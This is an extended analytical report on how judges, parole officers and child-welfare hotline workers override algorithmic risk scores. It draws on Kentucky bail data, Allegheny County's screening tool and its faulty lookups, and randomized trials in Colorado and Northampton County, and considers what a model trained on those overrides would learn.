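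Judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for every 10-percentage-point difference in that share. The relationship remained about as strong when Albright accounted for the judge's race, gender, experience, election contests and past misconduct rates, as well as the county's population and crime. But it lost statistical significance once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural, so the racial pattern may partly reflect differences between urban and rural courts.

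Judges in New York City also override their tool's recommendations inconsistently across races, according to research by the Data Collaborative for Justice that Shang (2025) summarizes in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*.

### What a system trained on these overrides would learn

Albright's slides for the later study show that 94.8% of white defendants and 91.5% of Black defendants would have avoided money bail if Kentucky's judges had always followed the recommendation. In practice, 46% of white defendants and 36.7% of Black defendants avoided it. Judges must therefore have overridden at least 51% of the lenient recommendations for white defendants and at least 59% of those for Black defendants.

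A system that learned naively from these decisions would tend to recommend money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, because judges usually required it. It would undo the reform, which was meant to change what judges were doing.

The system's inputs would determine what it learned about race. In the two-county example, a system given the county would copy each judge and reproduce the gap of nearly 10 points. Removing race from the data would make no difference, and a developer who checked each judge for unequal treatment would find none. A system without the county would treat everyone with the same score alike, because its data would show only that 40% of them were released. The gap would disappear, but the 40% would only be an average of two judges' habits and would contain no information about who was dangerous.

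Leaving out county and race would not fix unequal treatment by the same judge. Black defendants in Kentucky's data have more missed court dates and felony convictions on average. If a judge overrides more often because a defendant is Black, a system trained without data on race may attribute some of those overrides to the missed court dates and convictions, and give them too much weight as reasons for money bail.

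A developer could try to avoid these problems by keeping only the kinds of overrides that led to good outcomes. Parole looks like a promising place to try this, because people on parole live in the community whether their supervision is strict or mild, and the state records their arrests. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose risk scores were next to a cutoff between two levels of supervision. Officers supervised 1,254 of them more strictly than the algorithm recommended and 941 less strictly. After various adjustments, those supervised more strictly than recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested within three years than those whose officers followed the recommendation. Lenient overrides made no detectable difference.

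Assamidanov and Powell conclude that the officers' harsh overrides reduced reoffending, but their evidence is weak. The officers chose whom to override, and the people they placed under stricter supervision were older and had fewer past drug arrests (1.3 on average, against 1.9 for those whose officers followed the advice), so they may have been less likely to be arrested anyway. This group also had more convictions for violence, which is why Assamidanov and Powell argue that the officers picked riskier people and that the true benefit is even larger. They describe the assignment of officers to parolees as random, but their main calculation does not use that assignment to separate the effect of an override from the officer's choice of whom to override.

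Even if the benefit is real, it might come from the extra supervision rather than from the officers' judgment. If stricter supervision reduces arrests for everyone, choosing people at random would have worked as well, and the officers' choices would be no use for improving the risk score. Those choices might also be unfair, since white people made up 43% of parolees whose officers followed the advice but only 35% of those with harsh overrides.

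### When a recommendation takes the blame

The cases where Kentucky judges followed the recommendation also need explaining. The risk levels were already available before the reform, so Albright could study whether a recommendation changes decisions even when it adds no new prediction.

Albright compares two theories. In the first, judges use a recommendation only as information about risk. Kentucky's recommendation should then have had no effect, because it followed automatically from a risk level that judges could already hear. In the second, a recommendation also changes the consequences a judge faces for a mistake, so lenient decisions should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

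Albright's model of the second theory works like the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's formula, but in reverse: advice to release makes a bad release less costly for the judge. Let p be the probability that a defendant released without money bail gets into trouble, and M the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let q be the probability that a defendant who is given money bail stays in jail, and J the cost the judge attaches to jailing someone. The judge requires money bail if p is higher than

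threshold = q × J / M.

Suppose q is 50%, J is 1 and M is 4. The threshold is then 12.5%, so a defendant with a 15% risk gets money bail. If the legislature's advice to release lowers M to 2.5, the threshold rises to 20% and the same defendant is released without money bail, although the facts and the judge's estimate of the risk have not changed.

#### Testing the theory

Albright tested this using about 131,000 Kentucky cases. The share of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, but it did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants. However, the reform had also made officers report the risk level every time, which could account for part of the increase.

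Albright therefore looked at the boundary between scores of 13 and 14. Defendants just below it had a moderate label and, after June 2011, a recommendation for release, while those just above it had a high-risk label and no recommendation. After the reform, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient with defendants just below the boundary than with those just above it. The gap had already been 6.5 points before the reform, because of the label and because defendants just above the boundary more often had felony convictions. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

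That figure is still slightly too high if some judges had not been hearing the labels before the reform. To estimate how many had, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The difference in leniency there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had used the labels in about 80% of cases. The remaining 20% could have added to the apparent effect of the recommendation, so

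effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × effect of the label.

The label's effect at the upper boundary is at most 8.1 percentage points, which puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges were lenient in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so the recommendation increased leniency by roughly 30% to 40%. The estimate is less precise than the size of the dataset suggests because it relies on less than three months of data from before the reform.

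A simpler check by Albright supports this. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, for people arrested for misdemeanors who scored zero on the checklist. Judges hardly need a tool to see that someone with no record and a minor charge is low risk.

#### Is it really blame?

These results count strongly against the theory that recommendations work only as information. The evidence that blame influenced judges is more indirect, because judges who felt obliged to follow the legislature's wishes, or who didn't want to give a reason on the phone, would have produced much the same numbers. Albright does give examples of officials worrying about blame, including a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

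Elections provide more evidence, because they give judges more reason to fear blame. Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges facing competitive partisan elections followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote. Releasing a high-risk defendant against advice would have given an opponent an easy line of attack. Kentucky's recommendations pushed judges towards release instead, but following them was also the safer choice for the judge. Kentucky's judges are elected too, and Albright suggests that those in racially mixed counties may expect less protection from the recommendation, which would help explain why they followed it less.

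Many of Kentucky's acceptances are poor evidence that the judge agreed with the advice on its merits. After the reform, about 46% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail, but about 31% would have done so anyway, so up to a third of the acceptances may be due to the reform itself. A system that treated the acceptances as independent judgments in favor of release would be learning partly from the legislature's own advice.

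### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia uses a risk score at sentencing to identify people convicted of nonviolent felonies, such as theft or drug offences, who could safely get an alternative to jail or prison. Judges do not have to follow the recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society, the strictest judges divert about 20% of low-risk offenders to these alternatives, while more lenient judges divert nearly 70%. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, also found that judges varied widely in how they used the tool and were divided in their opinions of it.

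Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores in Virginia influenced sentences, but that judges were consistently more lenient with young defendants than the scores implied. Youth raises the score considerably because young people reoffend more often. Judges, however, have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, because they regard young people as less responsible for what they do. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and they think this leniency is part of the reason.

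The defendant's age is already in the score, so these overrides are not based on private information. They look like errors if the only purpose of the sentence is to prevent further crimes, because a judge who jails a 45-year-old with a low score and sends home a 20-year-old with a high one has released the person more likely to reoffend. But courts also punish according to blame, and a judge may know that the 20-year-old is the greater risk and still think he deserves less punishment.

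Stevenson and Doleac point out that earlier studies may have overestimated how badly judges predict by counting this kind of leniency as a mistake. The objection is stronger for sentencing, where the score covers only one of the court's purposes, than for bail, where judges must by law consider only whether defendants will return to court and stay out of trouble.

Researchers could test whether judges misunderstand the risk or have a different goal by showing a randomly chosen group of them the reoffending rates for each age. Judges who had wrongly believed that young people were safer should become stricter with them, while judges who thought them less blameworthy should carry on as before. A developer could then keep the prediction of reoffending separate from the decision about how much youth should count. Training one score on the overrides would mix the two, and the system might wrongly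 rate young people as less likely to reoffend.

Even a deliberate, consistent pattern of overrides may not be worth copying. Albright notes that Stevenson and Doleac's research also suggests that judges are more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. A court can defend leniency towards young defendants as a judgment about responsibility, but it has no such defence for leniency towards white defendants. A system trained on the overrides alone could not distinguish the two patterns, because both would appear in the data as leniency towards one group.

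## Child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed a racial gap when they departed from a risk score, whereas Kentucky's judges widened one when they overrode their tool's advice. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the score in August 2016 to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. For about the first year and a half, a software fault showed workers many wrong scores, yet they still picked out many of the cases whose risk the tool had understated. They clearly did not follow the tool blindly, but it is much less clear that they judged risk better than a working tool would have. They could look up the correct records themselves, and they mostly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted events over the next two years.

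### How the tool works

When a report comes in, a call worker takes down the details, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate the rest, most of which concern neglect.

The records can hold hundreds of facts about a family, including earlier reports, arrests and mental health care, which is more than a worker can easily weigh. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns these facts into one number. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the two models in the tool's first version. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county dropped the current report, and the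 other whether the child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated.

Each prediction became a score from 1 to 20, with 20 for the riskiest twentieth. Staff see only the highest score across both predictions and all the children in the report. Suppose one child scores 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scores 10 and 3. The screen shows 15, and the worker cannot tell from that score which child or prediction produced it.

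If any child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" flag. Staff can still drop the report, but only if a supervisor approves and records the reason. Below that level, the first version of the tool made no formal recommendation. Interviews by Cheng and colleagues suggest that workers nevertheless took a score of 15 or more as advice to investigate and a score below 10 as advice to drop the report. Several were unsure how to interpret the scores in between. An override is therefore clear only when staff drop a flagged report. For all other reports, researchers have to choose a cutoff before they can count overrides.

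### Wrong scores on the screen

The tool looked up each family's data in the county's databases at the time of the call, and the fault made some lookups return zero, so a father with three arrests could count as having none. The county later found the fault and recalculated the scores, which let researchers compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

Most of the errors understated the risk. Counts from a 2022 reanalysis of 10,946 reports by De-Arteaga and colleagues work out to 53% of scores too low, 24% too high and 22% right, though many of the wrong scores were only slightly off. The fault also hid the mandatory flag in 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had one, and mistakenly added a flag in only 41.

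In their original 2020 study, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared cases with similar displayed scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30% of the rest. If workers had followed only the displayed score, the two rates would have been equal. The workers' choices seemed to be sound, since the agency opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations in the understated group but only 15% of the others.

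The hidden flags also made little difference, which is evidence against omission errors. Among cases that should have been flagged, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the foster-care score shown was more than 12 points too low.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag but 57% of those flagged by mistake, which suggests they recognized some of the false flags. But the 57% is based on only 41 reports, so chance alone could easily move it by 15 points in either direction.

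The reanalysis also found some evidence of automation bias. It adjusted for the correct score, the type of allegation and the individual worker, and found that staff were more likely to investigate a wrongly flagged report than a similar report without a flag. Those investigations less often led to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Both are compatible with workers resisting false flags more than true ones, since workers may still have investigated some families only because dropping the report meant going to a supervisor.

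### What the workers could see

A worker who never looked at the score would have produced the same pattern at scores of 11 to 15. The families whose risk the tool understated had more worrying records, so anyone judging them from the call and the files would have investigated them more often, without needing to notice that the score was wrong.

The workers did not ignore the tool in general. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58% before. The increase is puzzling because the fault hid most of those flags. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the tool still showed fairly high scores for most of these cases, and that it may have led workers to pay more attention to a family's history in the files.

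The workers also had an unusual advantage because they could look up the correct number in the county's database when the tool read a zero. The study therefore shows that people with access to the source records can make up for corrupted inputs. To show that they also improve on correctly computed scores, researchers would have to compare overrides of those scores with what happened to the children.

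One result in the reanalysis comes close to doing this. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the score shown was too low as when it was right. Among the reports that staff investigated, the odds that the family got services or that the agency reopened an old case were also about 2.8 times as high when the score shown was too low. The fault did not affect reports at random, and workers seem to have noticed something about these families that even the correct score missed.

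The trouble is that the agency's own staff decide who gets services, and their decisions are not fully independent of the call workers' judgment. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that investigators work in separate regional offices and do not see the score. Investigators may still share the call workers' ideas about which families need attention. Because of selective labels, nobody knows what an investigator would have decided about the families whose reports the workers dropped.

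A developer could learn little from most of these corrections except that the lookups were broken. If a new model were trained on the faulty inputs and the workers' decisions, the data would include many families with zero recorded earlier reports whom workers investigated anyway. The model could learn to treat a clean record as a sign of danger, and after the county repaired the lookups, it would give high scores to families who truly had no history. The same cases would be more useful as a test, in which the developer enters the correct records and checks that the score rises.

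#### Experience

The workers' success may also depend on how they learned the job. Many had screened calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but they could not test this with their data. The tool also influenced experienced workers. Even among those who had handled at least 500 cases both before and after its arrival, decisions moved towards its scores.

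Years on the hotline do not necessarily make workers better at predicting outcomes either. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, call workers almost never learn what happened to a family after the decision, except in the rare cases where a child died or nearly died. So they get very little feedback on their predictions, though they get plenty of practice at finding facts in the files. That fits the results of the fault, which tested whether workers could find facts that the tool had lost. A developer therefore could not assume that overrides by senior staff were more accurate.

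### Two baselines for the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and no one else. In data from August 2016 to May 2018, the policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 9 points under the workers' actual decisions.

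In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that the data had problems, including identity numbers that mixed up some children, and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole study in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the shares of Black and white children investigated, followed by the gap in percentage points.

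| Who decides | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2%, gap 11.3 | 50.5% and 42.7%, gap 7.8 |
| Tool alone, cutoff of 15 | 71.0% and 51.0%, gap 20 | 67.9% and 50.0%, gap 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% and 52.8%, gap 9 | 50.2% and 43.1%, gap 7.1 |

The main finding held up, since the tool alone would still have had a gap more than twice as wide as the workers'. But the cutoff may account for some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues had chosen a cutoff of 15 partly because it gave a similar overall rate to the workers', but in the corrected data, the tool alone would have investigated about 59% of these Black and white children, while the workers investigated about 47%.

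The 2022 reanalysis of the fault avoids this problem by having the tool select only as many reports for investigation as the workers did. The tool would have selected 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports, a gap of 15 points. The workers selected 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The workers therefore still narrowed the gap when the overall investigation rates were equal, but by 6 points rather than 11.

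#### Why the workers' gap was smaller

The workers overrode the cutoff in both directions. In the original data, they dropped reports about 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children when the cutoff would have led to an investigation. They also investigated 13.1% of Black children and, by the study's totals, about 19.5% of white children whose reports would have been dropped under the cutoff.

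Some workers told Cheng and colleagues that they consciously tried to reduce racial disparities. For others, the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome", as one supervisor put it. Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, and too low if they had little. A family that uses private therapists, for example, leaves fewer traces in county records. Black families have more history with public services on average, so correcting for it would narrow the gap as a side effect. Five caseworkers also said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. But workers could be wrong about how the tool weighs public services, since the county says receiving benefits such as food assistance lowered the score for 45% of families.

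A smaller gap is not in itself a sign of good judgment, because careless overrides would shrink it too. Suppose supervisors reversed a share r of the tool's decisions by drawing lots. Some families would lose an investigation and others would gain one, and the rates for both groups would move towards 50%, so that

new gap = old gap × (1 − 2r).

The workers departed from the cutoff for about 36% of children in the original data. Reversing that many decisions at random would have cut the gap from 20 points to about 6, less than the workers' 9. The interviews make clear that the workers were not choosing at random, but the size of the gap cannot show whether they chose well.

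Cheng and colleagues also did not establish how much of the gap was unfair. If children in one group face more danger on average, some difference in investigation rates may be justified, and a policy that removed it could leave children at risk.

#### What the tool did to the workers' gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead used the workers' decisions before the tool as the baseline and measured how the racial gap in investigations changed after the tool was introduced. Using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, they found that workers had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, it reduced the gap by 6.0 points, or about two-thirds.

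They call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide without people. That is a fair objection when judging whether the county was right to adopt the tool. But finding out what the overrides did requires comparing them with the tool's advice.

The two findings can both be true. A racial gap can arise because workers treat families with the same score differently, or because more Black families have high scores. The mandatory flag works against unequal treatment by setting the same default for every family above the threshold. Rittenhouse and colleagues think it brought in high-risk white families workers would previously have missed. An automatic cutoff would also remove unequal treatment at the same score, but the racial gap in investigations would then match the gap in the share of families scoring above the cutoff. In the corrected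 data, 68% of Black children and 50% of white children scored 15 or more.

Among 29 call workers who handled at least 20 reports both before and after the tool arrived, several had large racial gaps beforehand. The gaps also varied much less from worker to worker afterwards. A log of overrides from before and after such a change would reflect the county's default as well as the workers' own judgment.

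The overall reduction of 3.3 points is less certain than the reduction among high-risk reports. In the yearly estimates, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool arrived and then partly rebounded, while the drop among high-risk reports lasted. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a gap of 9 points both before and after the tool, and the corrected data in the table show a fall of less than a point. Both of those studies start in 2015, so they cover much less time before the tool.

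Rittenhouse and colleagues also assume that nothing else changed the gap at the same time. They found no clear trend beforehand, but the county gave the tool to everyone at once, so there was no group of workers without it. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool and still work with the county, as the paper discloses. *Better Together* (2025) offers support from a field experiment in a different setting, where access to a risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations among low-risk children.

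To separate unfair differences from justified ones, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared children with the same estimated chance of entering foster care within six months if left at home. On this measure, the gap fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. They also found that, among children whose reports workers dropped, fewer of either race entered foster care within six months. These results suggest the tool did not narrow the gap by making decisions worse, as long as foster care is a reasonable sign of which children were in danger.

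### What the tool predicts and what workers want to know

Many hotline workers don't think foster care or another report within two years is the right outcome to predict. Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021, three years after their data ended. Instead of trying to predict either outcome, the workers asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds, and whether the person looking after them was on drugs.

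The workers had several objections to the outcomes the tool predicted. A second report may have nothing to do with the first, or may come from a former partner in a feud. One divorced couple had reported each other three times without any evidence. Some children enter foster care because of a conflict with their parents rather than abuse, while many children in danger never enter it. Foster care also depends partly on the county's decision to investigate, since no one else can remove a child. The tool's designers stopped predicting new reports in 2018 but kept predicting foster care placement.

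The difference in aims was partly deliberate, because the designers wanted workers to consider long-term risk as well as immediate safety. A worker who overrides a high score may therefore agree that the family's long-term risk is high and still see no reason to send someone today.

Workers also overrode the tool because of facts missing from its inputs. One caseworker wanted to investigate a low-scoring family because the mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine, and the tool's inputs don't include the caller's allegations. Another wanted to drop a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so there was little point in investigating the home. Both workers could have made these choices while accepting that the score accurately reflected the family's history.

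#### Scoring the overrides

Cheng and colleagues scored the tool and the workers against the outcomes the tool predicts. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a dropped report as correct if neither happened. The tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

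This measure strongly favours not investigating. Even among children who scored 20, only 35.5% had either outcome in the original data. Investigating no one would have been more accurate than both the tool and the workers, if the outcomes had stayed the same. The correction lowered the workers' investigation rate by about 10 percentage points, which probably helps explain why their accuracy rose.

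Investigating a family changes what happens next, so the outcomes would not have stayed the same. Suppose a caller says that a toddler has had nothing to eat since yesterday, and the family's score is 4. The worker overrides the score, and an investigator finds an empty kitchen, arranges food and helps the parents claim benefits. The child stays at home and nobody calls again. Under the measure, the override counts as a mistake, although the worker did what the hotline is for. Dropping the report would have counted as correct if no one had called back, even if the child had gone hungry for a week.

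Cheng and colleagues compare this kind of scoring to judging workers on "a game that they are not playing". But a developer who excused every override as a difference in goals would never find out whether workers with sound goals were judging immediate danger poorly. Testing the workers fairly would require an outcome closer to what they care about. One possible measure is injuries that put children in hospital, although hospital records would still miss the hungry toddler. Cheng and colleagues cite research that found more of these injuries among children with high scores on the tool's second version, so the tool's predictions have some relevance to safety.

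As with youth in Virginia's sentencing, a developer would do better to treat the risk of foster care and the child's current safety as separate questions. County supervisors must already record why they drop a flagged report, and those notes could help by distinguishing "the child is already in custody" from "the home is safe tonight" and "the tool has the wrong father". The first is a reason not to visit, the second is about current safety rather than the risk of foster care, and only the third is a correction to the score.

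## Randomized trials of risk scores in child protection

In a randomized trial in Colorado, teams of child-protection workers could see a risk score for some families but not for others. *Better Together*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills (revised February 2026), uses hospital records and reports 21% fewer admissions for injuries among children whose scores the teams could see. Yet the teams did not investigate high-scoring children any more often when they could see the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers were partly judging where a visit would help, whereas the score predicted which children were at risk. In a second trial, in Northampton County, supervisors who had a score did more for the highest-risk children, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

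### The Colorado trial

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large county. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about six workers reviewed the new reports of abuse and neglect and chose to investigate about 30% of the families. The tool, which was similar to Allegheny's, scored each child from 1 to 20 for the chance of entering foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. The score summarized family history that workers could nearly always look up themselves, and it did not use the current caller's allegations. The tool did not recommend whether to investigate or drop a report.

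The trial randomly assigned each family to have its score shown to the team or hidden. Families kept their assignment if someone reported them again. The analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The investigators who visited homes did not normally see the score.

Grimon and Mills matched the children to statewide hospital records. In Allegheny, the agency's own decisions had shaped most of the available outcomes, but an agency does not decide which children go to an emergency room with a broken arm. Hospital records also cover every child, investigated or not, which solves part of the selective labels problem. They still cannot show how a child whose report the team dropped would have fared after an investigation.

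### Fewer injuries

There were about 17 injury admissions per 100 children without the score and 13 with it. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The January 2025 version reported a 29% fall, using only the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year. The newer figure includes all the children, even those who entered so late that the hospital data cover only a few months after they entered.

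Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries, self-harm and avoidable emergencies, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when workers had the score, about a ninth of the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 5% of the time. They had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not the way to combine them, though most other ways of combining them gave similar results. The index in the paper's 2025 version used only five kinds. There was no detectable change in new reports to the agency or in foster-care placements. These results are reasonable but not conclusive evidence that showing workers the score protected children.

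The evidence on inequality is weaker. Without the score, average harm was higher for girls and for Black, Hispanic and low-income children than for other children, and the estimates suggest that the score reduced these gaps by more than half. A software error led earlier versions of the paper to report the overall change as highly significant, but chance could explain the corrected estimates. The trial also found a smaller racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children, but it included only 170 Black children, so this finding needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

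### Which families the teams chose

Teams that saw the score investigated about as many families as teams that didn't. In both groups, families with higher scores were hardly more likely to be investigated. If the score protected children, it probably did so by helping teams choose better among families with similar scores.

Grimon and Mills tested this using the 3,266 children whom the teams first decided not to investigate. A lottery decided when teams saw the score, so the cases with and without it started with a similar mix of children. Among the children left uninvestigated, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score, so teams with the score seem to have passed over safer children. That result is only borderline significant, but the investigators' findings support it. They found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen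 the score, compared with 6% when it had not.

The teams' notes suggest how the score, which summarized old records, could have helped. Teams that saw the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior" that compare the call with the family's past. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some of the effort of digesting the files, which left them freer to consider what the caller had just said. They can't rule out that seeing any number at all simply reminded workers to think about the family's history.

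### Predicted risk and the benefit of a visit

Children at high risk do not necessarily gain much from another investigation. Many of the high-scoring children in the trial already had an open case, and the agency had investigated 30% of those with the highest score within the previous year. What matters for the decision is

benefit of a visit = chance of harm without the visit − chance of harm with it.

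Suppose a team has two reports and only one investigator. Leo's family has a long history with the agency, and a caseworker already sees him every week. His chance of a serious injury this year is 20% without a new investigation and 19% with one. Mia's family has almost no history, but the caller says her mother's new boyfriend hits her. Her chance of a serious injury is 10% without an investigation and 4% with one.

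A perfectly accurate risk score would rank Leo above Mia. But investigating 100 children like Leo would prevent one injury, while investigating 100 like Mia would prevent six. A team that overrides this accurate score and investigates Mia instead makes the better decision.

The outcomes would make this override look like a mistake. If the team faced the same choice many times, 20% of the children it passed over would suffer a serious injury, compared with 4% of those it visited. A developer who treated the override as a correction would lower Leo's predicted risk, even though that prediction was accurate. To learn from the team's choice, a system would need a separate estimate of how much a visit helps, which requires data on similar children with and without visits.

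The difference matters less for bail. Jail prevents nearly all misconduct, so detaining the defendants at highest risk also prevents the most.

The trial offers only indirect evidence that workers were judging benefit. Grimon and Mills suggest this as a possibility, but their main test measures harm among children the team did not visit, which is a measure of risk. Teams could have done well on it without judging benefit, just by getting better at using private information about risk, meaning dangers the score leaves out, such as the boyfriend in Mia's case. Randomizing the visits themselves could separate the two explanations, but an agency could not do this for allegations it must legally investigate.

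### Workers with the score against the score alone

The lottery shows the effect of giving workers the score, but not whether they were right to depart from it, because no family in the trial got a decision from the score alone. The law requires the agency to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history, and forbids it to investigate others, even for a family with a score of 20. Grimon and Mills therefore used two methods to estimate what would have happened if the agency had relied more on the score.

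#### Handing every decision to the score

For the first estimate, they took the children whose scores the teams could not see, ranked them by score and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30%. The table shows how they filled in each child's outcome.

| | Score alone would investigate | Score alone would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Recorded outcome | Recorded outcome, assuming the child would have done as well without the visit |
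| Workers did not investigate | Recorded harm, minus an assumed benefit from the visit | Recorded outcome |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the score, because it means that cancelling the workers' visits does no damage. In the bottom left cell, Grimon and Mills calculated

harm after a visit = recorded harm − R,

where R is the assumed benefit. They did not let the result fall below the level for a child with no relevant hospital visits. Since nobody knows R, they tried a range of values.

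Workers with the score did better than this favourable version of the score alone if R was below one standard deviation, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and about as well if R was larger. One standard deviation is roughly twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not, so the smaller values are more realistic. Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the score are better together than either alone, but on children's health their estimates show only that the combination was probably not much worse than the score.

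The method also uses the same R for every child, although the example of Leo and Mia depends on the benefit differing between children. If workers mostly dropped reports about children like Leo, the true R for those children would be close to zero, and following the score alone would have wasted many visits. The true R could be large if workers overlooked high-scoring children in real danger.

The estimate of who would have been investigated needs fewer assumptions. It suggests that following the score alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose to investigate without the score. There was no sign of a larger reduction in harm for those groups.

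#### Requiring investigations at high scores

The second estimate keeps the workers' decisions but adds a rule, similar to Allegheny's mandatory flag, that they must investigate every family scoring above a high cutoff. The rule would affect only high-scoring children whose reports the workers would otherwise drop. Hospital records show what happened to those children without an investigation.

When teams could not see the score, the children who scored 20 and whom they did not investigate later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than the average child in that half of the trial. When teams could see it, the difference was only 0.1. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped when workers did not have the score, but it could have added much less once they were using it. The improvement at a score of 20 is again only borderline significant.

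This method does not need a value for R, but it assumes that a child who later had little harm would have gained little from an investigation. That could be wrong if the harm never led to a hospital visit, as when a child went hungry at home. The method also assumes that the extra investigations do not take staff away from other families. If these assumptions hold, workers who dropped a report despite the highest score usually made a reasonable decision, and a developer should not assume that they missed or misunderstood the score.

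### Northampton County

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a different pattern in a randomized trial covering 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months. Supervisors in Northampton County decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and the trial tested giving them a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and they found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

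If the extra placements and services caused that fall, the children at highest risk were also children who could benefit from more help. In that case, it would have been better to correct the decisions supervisors made without the score than to copy them.

However, later reports are a less independent outcome than hospital visits. Foster care alone could reduce the number of reports, because the child no longer lives with the reported family. Reports also depend on who is watching the child. In the Colorado trial, repeat reports from police were 12.5% lower with the score and those from education professionals were 7.6% higher, though chance could explain both differences. Grimon and Mills therefore regard repeat reports as a noisy measure of children's welfare.

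The decisions in the two trials also differed. The Colorado teams were deciding whether to investigate, and the seriousness of the new allegation often determined their choice. The Northampton decisions were about foster care and continuing services, which are much larger interventions, and a family's long-term risk may be a better guide to who needs them. A developer who learned from Colorado's overrides that high scores deserve little weight could not safely apply that lesson in Northampton.

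### Which scores workers discuss and which they ignore

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of workers discussing scores in another Colorado county, Douglas County, which was running a separate trial of a similar tool and had filmed team meetings soon after introducing it. The transcripts cover 207 reports from 41 meetings, in some of which the team had access to the scores. The workers knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have affected what they said.

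The teams discussed each report and reached an initial decision before looking at the score. If a low score matched a decision to drop the report, or a high score matched a decision to investigate, they noted the agreement and moved on. One worker said that a low score "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues found no case of workers questioning a score that matched their decision.

Workers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score expected to enter foster care, but the workers discussed only the number from 1 to 20. They could have agreed on a percentage above which they would investigate, but the transcripts show no sign that they did.

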